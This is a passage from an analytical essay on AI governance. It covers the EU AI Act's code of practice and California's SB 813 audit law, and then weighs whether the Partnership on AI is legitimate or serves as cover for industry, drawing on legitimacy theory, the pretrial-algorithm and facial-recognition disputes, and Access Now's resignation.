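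The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

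In November 2024, soon after the first draft of the code appeared, PAI urged the AI Office to keep the code open to revision, match its demands to the type of model and release, and extend it to organisations other than model providers. The final code places greater demands on providers of the most powerful models, but PAI probably deserves little credit for that because the Act already made the distinction. The code is addressed to model providers, so it does not broadly reflect PAI's third suggestion.

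Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Those that sign can point to the code as evidence that they meet their duties, while the rest must show this by other means and can expect more questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

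### California's plan for private regulators

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote California's SB 813 to propose "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications as safe. The state's Attorney General would designate them for three years at a time.

The bill made certification voluntary but encouraged it by offering developers legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a complete defence in court unless it had caused the harm intentionally. The protection also covered companies that used the model. To keep the protection, a developer would have to meet the private body's standards and disclose risks and incidents to that body.

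The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) strongly criticizes this bargain. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee's staff argued that this protection from lawsuits would discourage companies from looking for dangers, since knowing about one could help prove intent.

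They also doubted that the private bodies would stay strict. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to lower their standards. Under the bill, each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not change the certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

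Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster while remaining accountable to the government. This is a reasonable argument for letting outside experts write the standards, but a much weaker one for preventing an injured person from suing when those standards have been met.

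The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a developer with a meaningful certificate could use it as evidence without any new law. Business groups opposed the bill too, despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce found its terms too vague and objected to keeping industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards organisations.

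McNerney agreed to weaken the bill's liability protection for developers. Under the amended version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. The committee approved the amended bill 10–0 in April 2025. It stalled in the next committee in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The bill came back in January 2026 without the private regulators or the presumption. In their place, it proposed a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The legislature removed the commission in August and then passed the rest of the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

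The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving these organisations. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Developers do not have to hire an approved organisation. An approved organisation may accept payment from the developer it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do.

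Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

Other legislatures have considered making such audits compulsory. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an Illinois bill that the legislature had passed and sent to the governor. The bill would require developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor the internal material it needs and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. A draft federal bill would go further by having federally licensed verification organisations audit large developers twice a year and allowing a federal centre to refer problems to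 the Attorney General. Ohio was considering a proposal for verification organisations, and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme.

### Where enforcement comes from

PAI, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons rely on their members' voluntary cooperation. A company follows their advice or fixes a poor test result if it sees a benefit, perhaps because its customers care. GNI requires more of its members, who agree in advance to let an assessor see internal records and to accept the board's verdict. But a company can avoid assessment by never joining, and one that GNI expels can carry on as before.

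The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits as an incentive to participate voluntarily. The legislature later removed that protection, which gave developers less reason to volunteer. An audit under the enacted law may still help a developer win customers or defend itself in court, but a developer with something to hide can decline to be audited.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code, but it must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission can still investigate it. This power is useful only if the Commission has enough skilled staff to examine the models and is willing to act against large companies.

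Legal duties can also make voluntary assessment easier. GNI now lets its assessors rely on some of the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms, instead of repeating the work. Illinois's bill would give an AI auditor the kind of inside access that GNI's assessors have, and the developer could not legally refuse.

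## Are these bodies legitimate, or cover for industry?

Because PAI's guidance is voluntary, it has influence only if companies, governments and the public accept that PAI has some right to issue it. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) uses political scientist Fritz Scharpf's definition of legitimacy as a "socially shared belief" that a regulator has the capacity and authority to impose rules.

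People can believe a body is legitimate when it isn't. Critics suspect this is true of PAI and accuse it of serving as cover for industry. They say companies use its good name to look responsible or delay binding rules, without changing what they do.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

An institution's claim to be obeyed can come from who takes part and whom they represent, which is called input legitimacy, or from solving the problem, which is called output legitimacy. Scharpf linked input to government by the people and output to government for the people. If a town council sets new parking rules, residents who accept them because they elected the council are responding to input legitimacy, while those who accept them because they can now find a space are responding to output legitimacy.

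Residents might also accept the rules because the council held open hearings and explained its decision. This is process legitimacy, a claim based on fair, open and accountable procedure. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, called this part of governing "throughput" and argued that scholars of the EU had neglected it. In a later version of the paper, she warned that biased or corrupt procedure also casts doubt on a body's input and output.

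Mena and Palazzo adapted Scharpf's two ideas to bodies that have no voters. For input, they ask whether a body includes the people its rules affect, gives them a fair say, seeks agreement and works in the open. Schmidt would count some of these as process. For output, they ask how many of the relevant companies the rules cover, whether the rules fit the problem and whether anyone enforces them. They apply these tests only to bodies that set standards, not to those that only host discussion. This includes PAI because they count recommendations and guidelines as standards.

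### Who takes part

PAI's claim to input legitimacy rests on its mix of members and its evenly split board. By 2020 more than half of its 100 or so members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat (2020).

But no one elected these groups. They applied to join, and PAI's board let them in. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) warns that when participants select themselves, their conclusions may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. The warning is about exercises that gather the public's views, but Seger and colleagues also think multi-stakeholder bodies have a weaker claim than assemblies whose members are chosen by lot to mirror the population. A human rights group may know a great deal about people the police have misidentified with facial recognition, but those people did not choose the group and cannot replace it.

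Mena and Palazzo would reply that elections are impossible in such bodies, so the fair test is whether affected people are involved. PAI also needs less of a mandate than a parliament, since a company can ignore its advice without penalty. This defence weakens if lawmakers copy PAI's guidance into law, as some of its participants hope they will.

PAI does poorly even on the easier test, since its working group on foundation models included no union or consumer group. The problem is common. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), based on the non-profit's ten years of research, examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies. Of those that disclosed the members of their main decision-making body, only 13% included people from the affected populations.

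PAI has also struggled to represent the world's main AI developers. It called itself "a little more global" when the search company Baidu became its first Chinese member. Baidu left in 2020, leaving PAI with no Chinese members, according to the newsletter article *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. Baidu cited the cost of membership and its finances, while outside experts pointed to US-China tension. IndiaAI also discussed the departure in the context of US restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Both explanations could be true, though a company of Baidu's size could presumably have afforded to stay.

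### How PAI decides

PAI says that its Partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Outsiders have had trouble checking this. In 2020 VentureBeat reported that PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. One of those papers, the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, includes suggestions or text from around 30 to 40 Partners but does not attribute views to any of them, so a reader cannot tell whether a funder asked PAI to soften a passage.

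Confidentiality is useful because a company's staff may concede points in private that their employer would never publicly endorse. PAI has also become more open and has named the members of its foundation model group, though the list doesn't show who asked for which change.

Equal numbers of seats do not guarantee equal influence either. MSI Integrity found that civil society groups in the initiatives it studied often had too little money and staff to participate fully in technical, slow-moving negotiations. They also generally needed companies' support for any major reform, so companies could wear them down by delaying. PAI has a further imbalance because a company that leaves takes its money with it, whereas a non-profit can withdraw only its name and expertise.

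### Whether the guidance works

PAI defends its output partly by arguing that it can act sooner than a government. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It examines two PAI projects on synthetic media, the 2023 synthetic media framework and PAI's help in governing a Facebook competition to build software that detects AI-made videos.

Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for about an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in the projects: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe, who had not taken part.

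Several interviewees valued PAI's independence without thinking it was complete. One civil society participant told Leibowicz that PAI is "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but has "just enough distance" from the company. The participant reasoned that PAI would lose its place if it did too much for industry.

Interviewees also thought bodies like PAI could agree on norms and try them out before lawmakers were ready to act. An industry participant called voluntary guidelines "an important first step" towards agreement and a way to find ideas worth putting into law. Policymakers who had not worked with PAI said well-timed guidance from a multi-stakeholder group informed their own work.

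They were much less positive about enforcement. Many stressed that voluntary guidance cannot replace regulation. A second industry participant, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said such commitments were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". A policymaker joked that companies send Valentine's cards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, because it does not enforce its voluntary standards.

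Leibowicz has worked at PAI since it began and led both projects. She did the research in her own time for a doctorate at Oxford, and PAI had no editorial control over it. But she knew several of the interviewees professionally, and the 13 participants came from organisations that had chosen to join PAI's projects. She acknowledges these problems, and added the policymakers partly because they might be more critical. Since the interviewees had good reason to be kind to PAI, their praise for its independence deserves some caution, while their complaints about enforcement are more convincing.

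Efforts to improve input can also make output worse. Mena and Palazzo give the example of talks in the 1990s over a code of conduct for the Fair Labor Association, which deals with working conditions in factories. Companies, unions, universities and campaign groups took part, but they could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the campaign groups walked out. A smaller group might have agreed on a stricter code, or companies alone on a weaker one.

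### The industry cover argument

Critics' suspicions about bodies like PAI amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Companies fund the body and join it.
2. Membership improves their reputation, and they can cite it when someone proposes a law.
3. The body needs companies' agreement, so it weakens its guidance.
4. Nobody enforces the guidance.
5. Companies therefore carry on as before.

The best-known version of the charge that these bodies are cover for industry is The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a PAI member. Ochigame distinguishes laws that ban or sharply restrict a technology from laws that only require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias. Companies can accept adjustments, or no law at all, but they oppose bans. Ochigame argues that they promoted "ethical AI" to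 keep the discussion on principles and adjustments, and paid universities and non-profits to join in.

Companies belong to PAI and supply about half of its money, and its staff know this. That gives PAI a reason to avoid offending them, but doesn't show that PAI has acted on it.

The claim about reputation is also plausible, and even supporters of these bodies partly accept it. Mena and Palazzo tell companies that joining a legitimate initiative is likely to prevent some attacks from civil society. There is less evidence that companies use PAI to fight regulation. Ochigame describes Microsoft lobbying for laws requiring bias tests for facial recognition while several US cities were banning the technology. This fits the argument about what companies want, but Microsoft did not need PAI to do it, and the essay gives no example of a company citing its PAI membership to defeat a bill.

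PAI's own researchers ended their 2025 study of model providers by suggesting that voluntary guidance may not be enough. That also makes it harder for a company to cite PAI as a reason not to legislate.

### Pretrial algorithms and facial recognition

Ochigame's main evidence that PAI weakens its guidance comes from a dispute over bail. In 2018 California passed SB 10 to replace cash bail with a system that relied more on risk assessment tools. These tools use facts such as a person's criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again. That November, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to the state's Judicial Council, which had to address bias in the tools.

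Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft, which set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. They opposed the tools altogether, partly because arrest data reflect where and whom the police choose to search. One colleague wrote that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another complained that no non-profit "has any power in PAI" and that the non-profits' presence legitimized industry's position.

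The group urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave PAI. Ito privately agreed with some of the criticism, telling a hedge fund manager by email that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say" about such algorithms. The Media Lab remained a member.

PAI responded to the criticism by adding that many experts think it can never be just to detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", but the published report is tougher than that suggests. In it, PAI listed ten requirements that the tools largely failed to meet, and said that courts should not use a score alone to detain anyone. PAI also advised lawmakers to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not just with judges' current decisions.

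But PAI thought courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically, and it reported that its members disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups, took a firmer position, calling for ending cash bail and releasing most people before trial without any risk assessment tools.

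PAI's supporters can point to the report as a sign of independence, since it criticised a use of AI that several governments had already written into law. But the criticism seems to have done little harm to PAI's funders. Ochigame notes that none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial tools, because the market was small and the subject too controversial. *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a paper hosted on Microsoft's website, expresses doubt that AI would make the tools much more accurate.

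Facial recognition was a harder test, because Amazon and Microsoft sold it. PAI published an educational guide to the technology in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported campaigns for bans.

PAI therefore took a firm position on pretrial tools, where its funders had little to lose, and stayed neutral on facial recognition, where they had a lot to lose. Two cases cannot establish a motive, and there is a more innocent explanation for the difference. Nearly all the experts PAI consulted agreed that the pretrial tools were not ready, whereas its members were deeply divided over facial recognition. But if a body speaks only when its members agree, companies can effectively veto any criticism of their own products, whether or not they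 seek that power.

PAI's later studies of model providers are better evidence of independence, because their unflattering results covered some of PAI's own Partners.

### Does a lack of enforcement matter?

PAI does not claim to enforce its guidance. MSI Integrity studied more ambitious initiatives, which offer some assurance that members follow their standards. These included the Global Network Initiative but not PAI. After reviewing more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' procedures and interviewing hundreds of people, MSI Integrity concluded that such initiatives do not hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse.

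Many of the audit schemes had weak enforcement even on paper. Most did not require unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no complaints procedure. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. PAI would therefore gain little from copying a typical scheme.

Evidence of results was also scarce. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. The rest may have had an effect, but without such measurements governments have weak grounds for relying on them.

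MSI Integrity still thought these initiatives were useful for learning, building trust and trying out ideas, and potentially for developing norms. Most of PAI's work falls into these categories. On this view, PAI causes harm mainly if governments treat its work as a substitute for regulation.

Industry-led bodies can also become stricter. Mena and Palazzo describe the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which a US timber industry association set up in the 1990s. At first it let companies monitor themselves, and campaigners attacked it and supported a stricter rival, the Forest Stewardship Council. After about ten years, the industry scheme was nearly as open as its rival and had accredited independent inspectors, although companies could still choose not to use them. PAI is now about ten years old too, but it has never certified anyone, and it has no stricter rival that certifies AI companies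 across the same range of issues.

### Access Now's resignation

The industry cover argument ends with the claim that companies don't change, which is its hardest part to test. Access Now, an international digital rights group, tried to judge this claim from the inside by joining PAI in 2019. It hoped to help develop evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. Even then, it said that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them.

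Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year. In its letter to PAI's leaders, it said it had learned from the other members but that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It also said it had not found that PAI changed the attitudes of member companies or led them to consult civil society regularly.

Access Now also disagreed with PAI's approach, which was mostly to look for ways to reduce the risks of a technology while companies and governments kept using it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some uses, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It accepted that PAI could never adopt that position because its members' views differed so much, and decided to focus on governments that were considering bans.

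Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement in PAI. She cited Facebook and Microsoft joining the competition to detect AI-made videos, and PAI's work on fairness and transparency, though she would not name the companies that had changed anything in those areas. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact and isn't always in the best position to take a stance.

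Lyons was right that a year is a short time in which to judge a young organisation, and Access Now could not see every decision inside the member companies. But her answer was weak on the main point, because entering a competition is not a change in how a company builds or sells its products, and outsiders can't check a change at a company she won't name.

PAI's record in the six years since is mixed. The BBC says PAI's synthetic media framework has helped it, and the leading model providers have become more open in some respects, though perhaps for reasons other than PAI, such as new laws and pressure from customers. A better test would compare PAI's members with similar companies that never joined, but no one seems to have done this.
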